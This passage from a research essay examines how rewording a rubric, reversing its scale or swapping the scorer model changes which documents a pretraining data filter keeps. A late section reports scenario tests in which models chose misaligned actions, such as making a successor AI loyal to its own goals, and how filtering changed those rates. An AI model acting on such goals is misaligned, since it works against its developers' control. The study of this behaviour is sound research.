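A rubric can also be changed by reversing its numbers and keeping its descriptions the same. Kim and colleagues reversed rubrics in which 5 meant excellent and 1 meant poor, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then subtracted each new score from 6 to return it to the original scale. If a judge went only by the descriptions, its converted scores would match its original ones.

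They tested seven judge models on five datasets. In 34 of the 35 combinations, reversing the numbers lowered agreement by more than repeating the original rubric did, and in 30 the extra loss was above 0.02. On one dataset of summaries, the extra loss ranged from 0.027 for a Qwen3.5 model to 0.249 for GPT-4o mini. A larger Qwen3.5 model did worse than the smaller one on four of the five datasets.

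The repeat baseline changes how the judges compare here too. On the summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave matching scores 97.7% of the time when nothing changed, and GPT-5.4 86.2%. After the reversal, their rates were similar, at 80.8% and 81.9%. Reversing the numbers therefore reduced Gemma's agreement by 16.9 percentage points, about four times GPT-5.4's drop of 4.3 points.

This matters for value filters because both directions are in use. Maini and colleagues' harm scale gives the worst documents the highest scores, while a filter meant to keep the best documents would normally score those highest. A developer who changed "5 = most harmful" to "5 = least harmful" might expect the same corpus after adjusting the cut-off, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it would be somewhat different. How different is hard to guess. The effect could be smaller than the one they found, because a harm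 score and a safety score both seem natural, whereas giving excellent work a 1 goes against how most people use a five-point scale. A test of paraphrases should keep the numbers as they are and treat a reversal as a separate experiment.

### From short answers to web pages

Some of this should apply fairly directly to value filters, because a value filter's scorer does the same basic job as these judges. It reads instructions and a text, then returns a number or a verdict. There is no obvious reason it would be free of noise or unaffected by the order of clauses. A repeat baseline is just as necessary for value filters, since the need for one doesn't depend on the kind of text.

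The size of the effect is much less certain. Long web pages often mix good and bad conduct, as in the story about the accountant, and the choice between "outweighs" and "predominates" matters only for such mixtures. Rewording would therefore affect scores more for these pages than for one-sentence statements. The example rubric also describes every level, while the JudgeSense instructions for coherence define only the top and bottom of the scale. Detailed descriptions might keep scores stable, or they might give each paraphrase more chances to change the meaning. None of these experiments varied the amount of detail in the rubric.

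The mix of documents also differs. Half of the statements in the JudgeSense factuality task were true, and human annotators labelled 65% of the texts in Weng and colleagues' main sample as unsafe. By contrast, most web pages would get a 0 for honesty under nearly any wording, so agreement over the whole pool would be weak evidence of agreement on pages near the cut-off.

These experiments also test only the judge's own answers, while most large filters use a student classifier trained on them. Random errors in the labels should partly cancel when the student learns from hundreds of thousands of examples. But if a wording consistently favours one kind of document, the student can learn that preference and apply it to the entire pool. If the wording raises only the scores of sermons and codes of ethics, those documents displace others from the kept set, even with a percentile threshold. A developer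 can detect such a shift by training one student per wording and comparing the share of each kind of document that each student keeps.

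## Testing a change of scorer model

Language models that score the same pages with the same rubric tend to rank them similarly, but some give higher scores overall. The best evidence comes from an educational-quality filter, for which three models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.83. One model gave clearly higher scores than the other two, so a fixed score threshold would have produced corpora of different sizes. There is less evidence for rubrics closer to values, and it is less reassuring. Given the same harm rubric, one model missed about half of the pages that another had rated moderately unsafe or worse.

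### The procedure

1. Choose at least three scorer models from different developers.
2. Give every model the same rubric, the same output format and the same part of each document. A model that sees only the opening of a long report is scoring a different text.
3. Draw one sample from the real pool and score it twice with each model. Count the documents that get no valid score.
4. Set a percentile threshold separately for each model, at the keep rate the filter will use. Compute the overlap share for every pair of models, and for the two runs of each model as the repeat baseline.
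5. Train a student classifier on each model's labels, with the same training documents and the same design. Run the students on documents that none of them trained on, and compute the overlaps again.
6. If the real filter has a fixed score threshold, apply that too and record how many documents each model and each student keeps.

Step 4 shows whether the models apply the rubric the same way. Step 5 better reflects what would happen to the corpus, because in most large filters only the student model scores the whole pool.

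With three models and 10,000 documents, step 3 takes 60,000 calls. Step 5 takes many more. For the FineWeb-Edu corpus, Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and the student trained on 410,000 of them (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). Doing that with three scorer models would take well over a million labels.

Training a student on a scorer's labels also changes which documents are kept, even when the scorer stays the same. On the 50,000 pages held back from training, the FineWeb-Edu student reached an F1 score of 0.82 against Llama's own labels, with a cut-off at 3. F1 is twice the number of shared documents divided by the combined size of the two sets. If the two sets were the same size, the student missed about 18% of the pages that Llama would have kept. The loss was larger if the figure is an average of the F1 scores for kept and removed pages. A test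 should include two students per scorer model, trained on labels from separate runs, and use their agreement as the baseline for step 5.

A student's scores can also be sensitive to small changes in a page. Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024) noticed this in *Zyda-2* when they merged several filtered corpora and a quality classifier often gave quite different scores to nearly identical pages. They suggest that the classifier may not be robust, or that some of the supposed duplicates were not duplicates.

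### Three scorer models and one educational rubric

The fullest published comparison is in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, where Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) describe their JQL filter. They reused FineWeb-Edu's rubric and first collected human scores for 511 pages that Llama 3 had already labelled for FineWeb-Edu: 100 at each score from 0 to 4, and the only 11 available with a 5. Each page was scored by three of the fifteen annotators, and at least two of the three gave the same score for 78.5% of the pages.

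The annotators needed a training session first. In a pilot without one, some of them partly misunderstood the task despite having the written guidelines. A scorer model gets only the written guidelines, so if people misread a rubric without training, different models could probably apply it differently too.

Ali and colleagues translated the 511 pages into 35 European languages and tested 12 models on them, always with the English rubric. They ranked the models by Spearman correlation with the human scores and picked the best model from each of three families: Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. The small Llama 3.2 3B did much worse than the rest and often returned something other than a whole number from 0 to 5, which the three chosen models rarely or never did.

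The three winning models then scored up to 500,000 pages in each language, three times per page. With a cut-off score of 3, Gemma kept the most pages, Llama fewer and Mistral the fewest. On the English pages with human scores, Gemma's scores tended to be one point too high, so it had one of the lowest F1 scores for matching the exact human score. But it ranked the pages better than any other model.

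The order of the pages was much more stable than the levels. Ali and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between the three models' own labels, and above 0.87 between students trained on those labels. Under the normal model, these correlations correspond to overlap shares of about 61% and 66% at a keep rate of 10%. Unfortunately, Ali and colleagues didn't publish the actual overlap, but they released the labels for 14 million documents, so anyone could count it at any cut-off.

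Choosing scorers by their agreement with people does not ensure that they agree with each other. If two scorers have correlations a and b with the same reference, the correlation between them can be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The JQL students had correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 with the human scores. Two scorers that each reach 0.74 could have a correlation of only about 0.1 with each other. Each would need a correlation of about 0.97 with the human scores to guarantee a correlation of 0.87 between the two scorers.

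The student models agreed more closely with each other than with human scorers. Noise in the human scores explains some of this. The models may also share some misreadings, which a test of overlap between models can't detect.

### The shared embedding model

All the JQL students use the same embedding model, Snowflake Arctic Embed, which turns a text into a list of numbers that summarises it. Ali and colleagues froze this model and trained only a small "head" on top, which makes up less than 1% of the student's parameters. The students therefore start from the same numbers for any given text and differ only in how they weigh them.

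Using the same embedding may have raised the students' agreement. If the embedding captures that a page is about fraud in an accounting firm, but not who behaved honestly, no student can learn to separate honest accountants from dishonest ones, whatever the labels. Two scorer models might score those pages differently, but the students' scores would not show the difference.

Two less worrying effects could also explain the rise from 0.83 to 0.87. The models' labels are mostly whole numbers, so they often tie, and ties usually lower a correlation. The students return decimals, which tie less often. Each student also averages out some of the random errors in the labels it was trained on.

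To separate these explanations fairly, one could train students on two embedding models and compare their scores. Ali and colleagues had nearly everything they needed for this. They trained 18 heads, covering three embedding models, three scorer models, and training sets with and without balanced scores. But they report only each head's correlation with the human scores. Changing the embedding model moved that correlation by 0.02 to 0.05, and changing the labels moved it by 0.02 to 0.03. By this measure, the embedding model matters at least as much as the scorer model.

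Two developers who independently built filters from the same rubric would probably choose different embedding models as well as different scorers. The documents their filters kept might therefore overlap less than those kept by the JQL students.

### Telling strictness from ordering

Two scorer models can keep different documents because one is stricter or because they rank the documents differently. As with two wordings, one can tell these causes apart by comparing the kept sets at the same score cutoff and again at equal keep rates. If the models differ only in strictness, the more lenient one also keeps every document that the stricter one keeps at the same cutoff.

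With whole-number scores, moving one model's cut-off can roughly equalise the keep rates. If Gemma scores most pages one point higher than Mistral, the fair comparison is between the pages Gemma scores 4 or higher and those Mistral scores 3 or higher.

Some common measures of agreement don't separate the two causes. Hugging Face used one of them, mean squared error, to choose a scorer for *FinePDFs* (2025), a corpus built from PDF files. The team had Claude Sonnet 4 and several candidate models score the same 10,000 samples, then averaged the squared differences between each candidate's scores and Claude's. They chose Qwen3-235B as the best overall compromise, partly for its speed and language coverage.

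The mean squared error has two parts:

mean squared error = (average difference)² + variance of the differences

Hugging Face kept the top 10% of documents in each language for its educational subset, so only the ranking mattered there, and choosing by error could have favoured the wrong candidate. A candidate that scored every document exactly one point above Claude would have an error of 1 but rank the documents identically. If a candidate instead matched Claude on 80% of documents and was one point too high or too low on the rest, equally often, its error would be only 0.2, but it would change which documents clear the cut-off. Gemma's high scores would also have increased its error in JQL. The error suits fixed cut-offs better, and Hugging Face did use one to remove spam.

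Ali and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold such as "3 or more" is not generally valid unless developers test it extensively for the scorer in question. They set a percentile threshold for each student instead. Their results support this argument even without Gemma. At a cut-off of 3, Llama's labels kept more pages than Mistral's, but the student trained on Mistral's labels gave higher scores on average than the one trained on Llama's. These figures come from different pages and measure slightly different things, but they suggest that a student can be more or less strict than the model whose labels it was trained on, so a cut-off that works for the labels may not work for the student.

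The argument for a percentile threshold is weaker when the filter removes harmful documents. A threshold set to remove the worst 5% will remove 5% whether 1% or 10% of the pool is harmful. If the rubric's levels mean something to the developer, a fixed score is the natural rule, but the developer has to check that each new scorer model assigns the levels the same way.

### When a scoring service changes

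Many filters call a scorer model through a company's servers, and the company can update the model under the same name, so the scorer can change without the filter's users choosing a new one. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such updates to Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. Perspective API has no written rubric, but both before and after the updates it scored whether a comment was rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion.

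RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings with toxicity scores from 2020 or earlier. When it was rescored in February 2023 with the same cut-off of 0.5, the number of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 openings moved out of the toxic set and only 232 moved in. About 98% of the new toxic set was already in the old one, so the change was almost entirely a shift in strictness.

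Under the normal model, sets of these sizes with this much nesting imply a correlation of about 0.96 between the old and new scores. Even at that correlation, a filter that keeps the top 10% would replace about a fifth of its documents when it switched from the old scores to the new ones. This is a rough estimate, partly because the collection deliberately contains far more toxic text than the web does.

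Some individual scores changed sharply. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and an opening about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose for several openings that contained slurs or disguised swearing. Most of these changes look like improvements, so a change in scores after an update does not prove that the new scorer is worse. But it can still change which documents are kept. A filter would have removed the sentence about Semen Padang in 2020 but kept it in 2023.

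Updates to a scorer also distort comparisons between old and new results. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then only about six months old. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Perspective's maintainers say they can't announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise benchmark operators to keep a control set of texts, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the results have changed. The same precaution would work for value filters. Labelling hundreds of thousands of documents can take weeks, and if the scorer were updated halfway through, the student model would be trained on labels from two different scorers. Rescoring a few thousand control documents with each batch would reveal the change.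 Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can avoid the problem by using the same copy throughout.

### Nemotron-CC's overlap table

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an English corpus from the chipmaker Nvidia, reports the lowest published overlap between two large quality filters. The team ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one snapshot of Common Crawl and counted the documents that each rated high quality.

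| Rated high by | Documents | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both classifiers | 1,152,821 | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu only | 4,022,294 | 35.4% |
| DCLM only | 6,184,540 | 54.4% |
| At least one | 11,359,655 | 100% |

The 10.1% is a Jaccard index, and different strictness explains little of it. The two sets are fairly close in size, yet neither contains much of the other. The contrast with Perspective's update is clear:

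| Comparison | Smaller set | Larger set | Share of smaller set inside larger | Jaccard index | Highest possible Jaccard index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective API before and after updates | 11,676 | 21,744 | 98% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| FineWeb-Edu and DCLM | 5.18 million | 7.34 million | 22% | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Su and colleagues also report that, across 13 snapshots, FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated 8% of tokens as high quality and DCLM's rated 11%. If those shares roughly hold for the documents in this snapshot, the pool had about 65 million documents, and two unrelated filters that kept the same numbers of documents would have shared about 580,000 of them. The real overlap is only twice that, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.10 and, under the normal model, a correlation of about 0.25 between the two classifiers' scores.

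This result doesn't isolate the effect of the scorer model, because almost everything else changed too. FineWeb-Edu's student model learned from scores that Llama gave under a rubric about teaching, which focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. DCLM's classifier had no rubric and learned to recognise text that resembles either instructions and answers for chatbots or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model trained on both corpora, describes DCLM's text as more diverse and conversational.

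The websites that each classifier rates highly fit this description. DCLM's classifier rated 64,831 pages from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange as high quality, while FineWeb-Edu's rated 17,853. For an online dictionary, the figures were 4,847 for DCLM's and 20,420 for FineWeb-Edu's. Fanfiction.net was among DCLM's top 20 sites but not FineWeb-Edu's, and the reverse was true of Britannica. The two classifiers' lists of the 1,000 sites with the most high-quality pages had 368 sites in common.

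The table is best read as a measure of how far two definitions of quality can diverge. It doesn't estimate how much two models would differ when applying the same definition.

### The same pages with labels from different models

Su and colleagues also ran a test that came much closer to changing only the scorer, though they published less about it. They had Mistral's 8x22B model and Nvidia's Nemotron 340B rate the 460,000 pages that Llama had scored for FineWeb-Edu, on the same 0-to-5 scale of educational value. They then trained a student model on each set of labels, using the same frozen embedding model as FineWeb-Edu. They describe the labelling as similar to FineWeb-Edu's but don't say whether the wording was identical.

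| Scorer model behind the student | Tokens rated high quality |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B (FineWeb-Edu) | 8% |
| Mistral 8x22B | 9% |
| Nemotron 340B | 14% |

With Nemotron as the scorer, the high-quality set was 75% larger than with Llama. Even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard index by tokens would be only 0.57. The Llama and Mistral sets could reach at most 0.89. Su and colleagues compare how well models trained on each selection perform, but they don't report how much the three students' selections overlap. The table therefore shows that the scorers differ in strictness, but not whether they rank documents differently.

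The size of the top group in their combined filter is indirect evidence of how much its three classifiers agree. They ranked all documents with the Mistral student, the Nemotron student and DCLM's classifier, cut each ranking into 20 equal groups, and gave every document the best of its three placings. The top group therefore contains every document that at least one classifier puts in its top 5%. It would hold 5% of documents if the three classifiers had the same top 5%, and 15% if their top 5% groups didn't overlap at all.

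In fact it held 12.6% of the tokens. If its documents were of average length, the Mistral and Nemotron students could have shared at most 47% of their top documents. But if its documents were more than about a quarter longer than average, the two students could have picked exactly the same top documents. Counting documents instead of tokens would have given a far more useful limit on the overlap.

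### Several scorers and a harm rubric

Maini and colleagues' harm filter is the closest published case to a value filter. Their rubric covers stereotypes, insults, extremist beliefs and bad advice as well as sex and violence, so applying it takes some moral judgement. They used scores from GPT-4o mini as the reference and tested how well other scorers reproduced those scores on held-out pages.

Some of those scorers were language models given the same prompt. Another was a student classifier built on the embedding model gte-base, and Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, was included for comparison. The final filter gave each page the higher of its scores from Qwen 2.5 7B and the student. GPT-4o mini rated some pages at or above each cut-off, and the table shows how many of those pages the other scorers also caught.

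| Scorer | Based on | Caught, cut-off at 1 | Caught, cut-off at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Same rubric | 89% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same rubric | 90% | 78% |
| Student (gte-base) | Labelled examples | 77% | 68% |
| Higher of Qwen and student | Both | 95% | 75% |
| Llama Guard | Its own list of harms | 10% | 26% |

At a cut-off of 3, labelled "moderately unsafe" in the rubric, Qwen missed nearly half of the pages that GPT-4o mini would have removed. The Jaccard index of the two models' removed sets was therefore at most 0.52, because it can't exceed the share of either set that is also in the other. The student came closer to GPT-4o mini than Qwen did at this cut-off, although only Qwen had the rubric. At a cut-off of 1, Qwen was closer.

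The published percentages are consistent with a test set containing 151 pages rated 3 or more. With that many pages, the margin of error on Qwen's 52% is about 8 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between 52% and full agreement.

These figures don't show how many extra pages each scorer would remove, so a scorer that flagged everything would catch 100%. Llama's 78% partly reflects this problem, because the Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o mini and human reviewers had scored 0. Measuring the share of pages caught made sense for Maini and colleagues, who wanted to miss as little harmful text as possible, but it is a poor test of whether two scorers would produce the same corpus.

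Qwen gave scores above 0 to many pages that GPT-4o mini rated safe, but it gave scores below 3 to half of the pages that GPT-4o mini scored 3 or above. The figures also don't show whether Qwen ranked the pages differently or ranked them much the same but used 1 and 2 where GPT-4o mini used 3. Lowering Qwen's cut-off until it removed as many pages as GPT-4o mini, then counting the pages both removed, would distinguish these explanations.

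Maini and colleagues chose their scorer model using 128 random pages from FineWeb. Most web pages score 0 on their rubric, so a sample of that size can reveal a model that is far too strict, but it contains few of the harmful pages that a removal filter is meant to remove. A comparison of scorers for such a filter should include more pages with scores near the cut-off.

The rubric also asks for a short reason with each score, which can show why scorers disagree. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation, apparently because the article jokes about a glowing ball in the sky. A small Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing "illegal activity". Both models misread the page, and a more capable scorer model should make fewer of these mistakes.

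Disagreements over a rubric about honesty may often come from differences in judgment rather than comprehension. Two models could both understand the story about the accountant but weigh her honesty against the fraud differently, so replacing either with a more capable model might not resolve the disagreement.

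## What the disagreement does to the corpus and the trained model

An overlap share shows how many documents change when a developer rewords the rubric or replaces the scorer model, but not what kind of documents they are. If the two filters differ only in which local news stories they keep, models trained on the two corpora will probably learn much the same things. If only one filter drops nearly all fiction, the models could differ a lot, even at the same overlap share.

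### Examining the documents that only one filter keeps

The scores from an overlap test already show which documents only the first filter keeps and which only the second keeps. Researchers should compare these two groups with each other, not with the documents that both filters keep, because those have higher scores on average and would look different anyway.

1. Label every document in the two groups by topic and format, and compare the shares. *Organize the Web* (2025) supplies classifiers that sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats.
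2. Compare the websites the documents come from and their lengths.
3. Look up where each document ranks under the filter that rejected it. A document just below the cut-off is a near miss, while one in the bottom half is a real disagreement.
4. Read about 100 documents from each group in random order, without knowing which filter kept them.
5. Do the same for two runs of the original filter, to see how different the groups look when only noise separates them.

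With 24 topics, about one will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level by chance, so a second sample should confirm anything surprising.

Topic is worth checking because filters unintentionally change a corpus's mix of topics. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education and on history, culture and politics than the corpus it came from, and a smaller share on business and entertainment. *AboutMe* (2024), which studied websites through their authors' descriptions of themselves, found that such topic preferences also favour text from people in some social roles over others. Format is worth checking too. If one group is full of encyclopedia-like pages, the scorer may be giving them high scores for their style, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found with FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

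When harm filters disagree, the differences can fall heavily on particular groups of people. A list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women that Stranisci and Hardmeier collected, and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. A quality filter based on Wikipedia removed more of the mentions of men (15.1%) than of women (12.7%). The gap was larger in the later audit by Stranisci and colleagues, among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The word list flagged 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans, while HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged 0.4%. These filters look for different things, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of rewording a rubric, but a single overlap figure for the whole pool would not have shown it.

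Reading the documents also shows whether a filter was right to reject them. The annotators in that audit would have kept 88.5% of the sentences a filter had flagged, although the sample contained more hard cases than the web does.

### The same overlap share with different losses

In this invented example, a developer compares the original scorer model with two possible replacements. Each of the three models keeps 1,000 documents, and each replacement keeps 800 of the documents that the original keeps.

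| Type of document | Replacement A: only original keeps | Replacement A: only A keeps | Replacement B: only original keeps | Replacement B: only B keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 80 | 78 | 10 | 104 |
| Memoir | 60 | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Fiction | 40 | 41 | 178 | 2 |
| Other | 20 | 19 | 4 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The overlap share is 0.8 for both replacement models. Replacement A swaps documents for others of the same types, most of which had narrowly missed the cutoff with the original model. Replacement B doesn't count characters in a story as "people", so it gives novels a 0 for honest conduct. The original model kept 200 works of fiction, and B keeps only 24.

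For the two groups to have the same mix of types, 3 of the 200 documents would have to change type with A and 176 with B.

Losing documents that narrowly miss the cut-off can still change the corpus substantially. If most fiction scored just above the cut-off, a replacement scorer that marked it down by a tenth of a point could remove nearly all of it. A scorer can also misread a few unrelated pages so badly that they miss the cut-off by a wide margin, yet losing them barely changes the mix of document types. The developer therefore has to check both the mix of types and the distance from the cut-off.

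Documents can also differ within a type even when the four types match. Replacement A might have swapped stories about whistleblowers for stories about charity donors, and both would count as news. The main reason to read a sample is to catch differences like this.

### The largest changes in rank

To inspect their French classifiers, Turki and colleagues used one trained only on French as the baseline and read the 20 documents that rose most and the 20 that fell most under each alternative.

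Switching to the classifier trained only on Nordic languages moved a page about a Paris park from about 328 millionth place to 8 millionth. The page has local history and botany between a table of opening hours at the top and Twitter handles at the end. An online shop page with an empty cart and a list of brands fell from 6 millionth place to 321 millionth. The pool held at least 328 million pages, so a filter keeping the top 10% would have kept at least the first 33 million or so. The switch would therefore have added the park page to the corpus and removed the shop page, and most readers would probably call both changes improvements.

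Other changes are harder to call better or worse. A classifier trained on Romance languages other than French moved a page of psalms from near the bottom of the ranking to about 83,000th place and moved a report on a sprinter's heat down by 304 million places. Turki and colleagues interpret this as a preference for formal and encyclopedic text over ordinary reporting. In a value filter, a similar preference would determine whether the model trained on the filtered text learns about good conduct from scripture or from the news.

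Their multilingual classifier moved a page of grammatical French nonsense down by 18.7 million places, which suggested that it was better at spotting incoherent text. To check, they generated 10,000 nonsense documents. The multilingual classifier did do better in French, but its advantage was much smaller in Spanish and absent in Chinese.

The documents that move the most show what two classifiers disagree about most, but typical swapped documents move much less, so an inspection also needs a random sample.

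### Benchmark scores after a change of scorer

Su and colleagues ran the closest test of whether the swaps affect a trained model. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on the documents that each of their classifiers rated highly, using a trillion tokens per model. Three of the classifiers had learned from educational scores that different language models gave to the same pages.

| Scorer model behind the classifier | Average of nine benchmarks | CommonsenseQA | Social IQA |
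| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B (FineWeb-Edu) | 59.0 | 53.6 | 45.8 |
| Mistral 8x22B | 58.1 | 46.9 | 46.2 |
| Nemotron 340B | 58.0 | 54.0 | 34.3 |

The averages differ by at most one point because larger gaps on individual benchmarks partly cancel. The Nemotron version scored 7.1 points higher than the Mistral version on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but 11.9 points lower on Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions. Without Social IQA, the Nemotron version would have the highest average, at 61.0, followed by the Llama version at 60.6 and the Mistral version at 59.6.

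On Social IQA, the benchmark closest to values, the model based on Nemotron's labels scored 34.3, about what guessing would give on questions with three possible answers. A fault in how some of the models handled the question format seems a likelier cause than a lack of text about social life in their training data. The model trained on the choices of DCLM's classifier also scored near chance, at 33.9, yet a model trained on the published DCLM corpus scored 45.6 in another of Su and colleagues' experiments.

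Su and colleagues report only one training run per classifier, so their results can't show how much of any gap is due to chance. Turki and colleagues' experiments with much smaller models give some indication. Their French baseline had an average accuracy of 40.9%. Retraining the language model with a different random seed gave 40.6%, and retraining the classifier on a different random sample of examples gave 40.1%. A one-point difference between two scorers could therefore be due to chance.

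Nemotron's set was also 75% larger than Llama's, so if both models were trained on the same number of tokens from their sets, training on Llama's set repeated documents more often. Any effect of the classifiers' choice of documents would then be mixed with an effect of repetition.

Some differences in benchmark scores seem to come from the content of the training data. *SmolLM2* reports that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on school-style tests such as MMLU and ARC, while one trained on DCLM did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which need more everyday knowledge. Su and colleagues' results for the two classifiers show the same pattern on ARC, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, but the DCLM version scored slightly higher on MMLU.

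Similar average scores don't show that the models would have similar values, because the nine benchmarks mostly test science, reading and common sense. A filter could remove every story in which someone admits a serious mistake, and a model trained on the remaining documents could still answer questions about photosynthesis just as well.

### If filters help mainly by removing noise

Very different selections can produce similar benchmark scores. FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers had only a tenth of their highly rated documents in common, yet the resulting average scores were 59.0 and 58.4. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* offers the possible explanation that quality filters work largely by removing bad text.

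The study covers classifiers trained to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this kind gives document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) measure how likely the document is to occur in the good set and in the web pool. A document can therefore score well because it resembles the good set or because it is unlike typical web text.

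Models with 350 million parameters generally did better on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, when the filter was stricter. But with good sets such as OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, the strictest filters made the model worse at predicting text from the good set itself. Some of these models predicted it less well than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. This suggests that the filter's benefit didn't come from finding text like the good set.

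In another test, the good set was a filtered fifth of the web pool, which was big enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. A second model reached 53.8% after training on the 1% of the pool that a new classifier rated most like that set. The study recommends using filters to remove bad data at scale, not to pick out a tiny "golden" subset.

Suppose two filters agree on which half of the web is junk but rank the better half quite differently. Models trained on each filter's top 10% would get most of the same improvement on benchmarks, even if the two selections had little in common, because both filters would remove the junk. Low overlap would therefore be fairly harmless for a quality filter. It would matter more for a filter meant to keep documents with good values, because removing spam doesn't teach a model honesty. That filter has to choose among the better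 documents, which is where the two rankings disagree. For a filter meant to remove harmful text, strong agreement about the worst documents would be reassuring.

It isn't clear that filters agree more about bad documents than good ones. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, found that a quality classifier matched the reference labels for 77% of high-quality documents but only 63% of low-quality ones. However, earlier filters had already removed some of the worst pages, and the test compared a classifier with its labels rather than with another filter. In the harm-filter test by Maini and colleagues, Qwen missed nearly half of the pages that GPT-4o mini rated moderately unsafe or worse. Developers can check their own filters by computing the overlap of the bottom 10% as well as the top 10%.

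Noise removal may explain much of the benefit, but it can't explain all of it. In the experiments with 350-million-parameter models, accuracy kept rising for four of the five good sets as the filter got stricter. Choosing among the better documents seems to matter too, at least for school science.

### A change of content that changed behaviour

The best evidence that filtering can affect a model's values comes from Tice and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without a blocklist that removed most discussion of AI. They replaced the removed documents with repeats of others to keep the corpus the same size. They gave the models thousands of scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one scenario, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own.

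| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on textbooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtered corpus kept about 91% of the original, which would count as high overlap in most of the comparisons above. But the missing 9% was nearly all about the subject of the test, a concentrated loss like replacement B's loss of fiction. Removing it moved the test results by 14 to 18 percentage points. General ability hardly changed. After post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, the two models averaged 0.49 and 0.48 on seven capability benchmarks.

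Adding documents had a larger effect than removing them. Synthetic documents about well-behaved AI made up only about 1% of the training data, yet misaligned choices fell to 9% and 6%. Many of these documents matched the scenarios in the article questions, but none matched the textbook questions, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers. This suggests that a small class of relevant documents can matter more to a value filter's effect than many ordinary ones. Two filters could share 95% of their documents and still differ on the few that affect behaviour.

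The result is limited evidence about filters because Tice and colleagues didn't vary a rubric's wording or a scorer model, and removing a whole subject is a much bigger change than a paraphrase should cause. They also trained only one model per condition, so their error bars cover different phrasings of the questions but not different training runs. The filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on a personality test for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues suspect that the filtered model had learned too little about AI systems to answer as one, which pushed its answers toward chance.

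The effect may also fade with further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. It then trained both copies, and one that had seen neither set, to reason about mathematics and code. The three models still came out in the expected order on the scenario questions, but with smaller gaps. The two copies trained on the AI documents scored about the same on most tests of chat behaviour, and the three models' averages didn't differ significantly across tests in which they acted as agents. These results show that multiple-choice scenarios alone are a poor guide to what a finished model will do. They don't show that the effects of a whole pretraining corpus would fade, because the documents were a late addition of about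 340 million tokens.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained separate models on the documents kept by two equivalent value rubrics and compared the models' behaviour. A small study of this kind would need four kinds of training data, matched in token count and repetition, with three training runs on each.

| Training data | What a comparison with the original filter measures |
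| --- | --- |
| Original rubric | Effect of the random seed, from the spread of its three runs |
| Original rubric, with new labels and a new student classifier | Effect of noise in the filter |
| Paraphrased rubric | Effect of the wording |
| Random sample of the unfiltered pool | Effect of having a filter at all |

To test a change of scorer model, the paraphrase would give way to the original rubric with a different scorer.

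Repeating the filter is necessary because changing only the language model's seed misses part of the noise, as Turki and colleagues' French results show.

Training a model on the unfiltered sample makes it possible to compare the effect of rewording the rubric with the effect of filtering. If filtering raises a model's score on an honesty test by 10 points and rewording the rubric changes it by 5, rewording has half the effect of filtering. If filtering doesn't change the score, finding no effect of rewording is uninformative, because the test or the filter was too weak to show one.

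The behaviour tests should include situations that resemble the filtered documents and others that don't. For the honesty rubric, these could be multiple-choice dilemmas, open-ended conversations in which a lie would please the user, and tasks where an agent could hide a mistake. The researchers should run each test before and after identical post-training and phrase every question several ways. They should choose the main measure in advance, since with dozens of tests a few will differ by chance.

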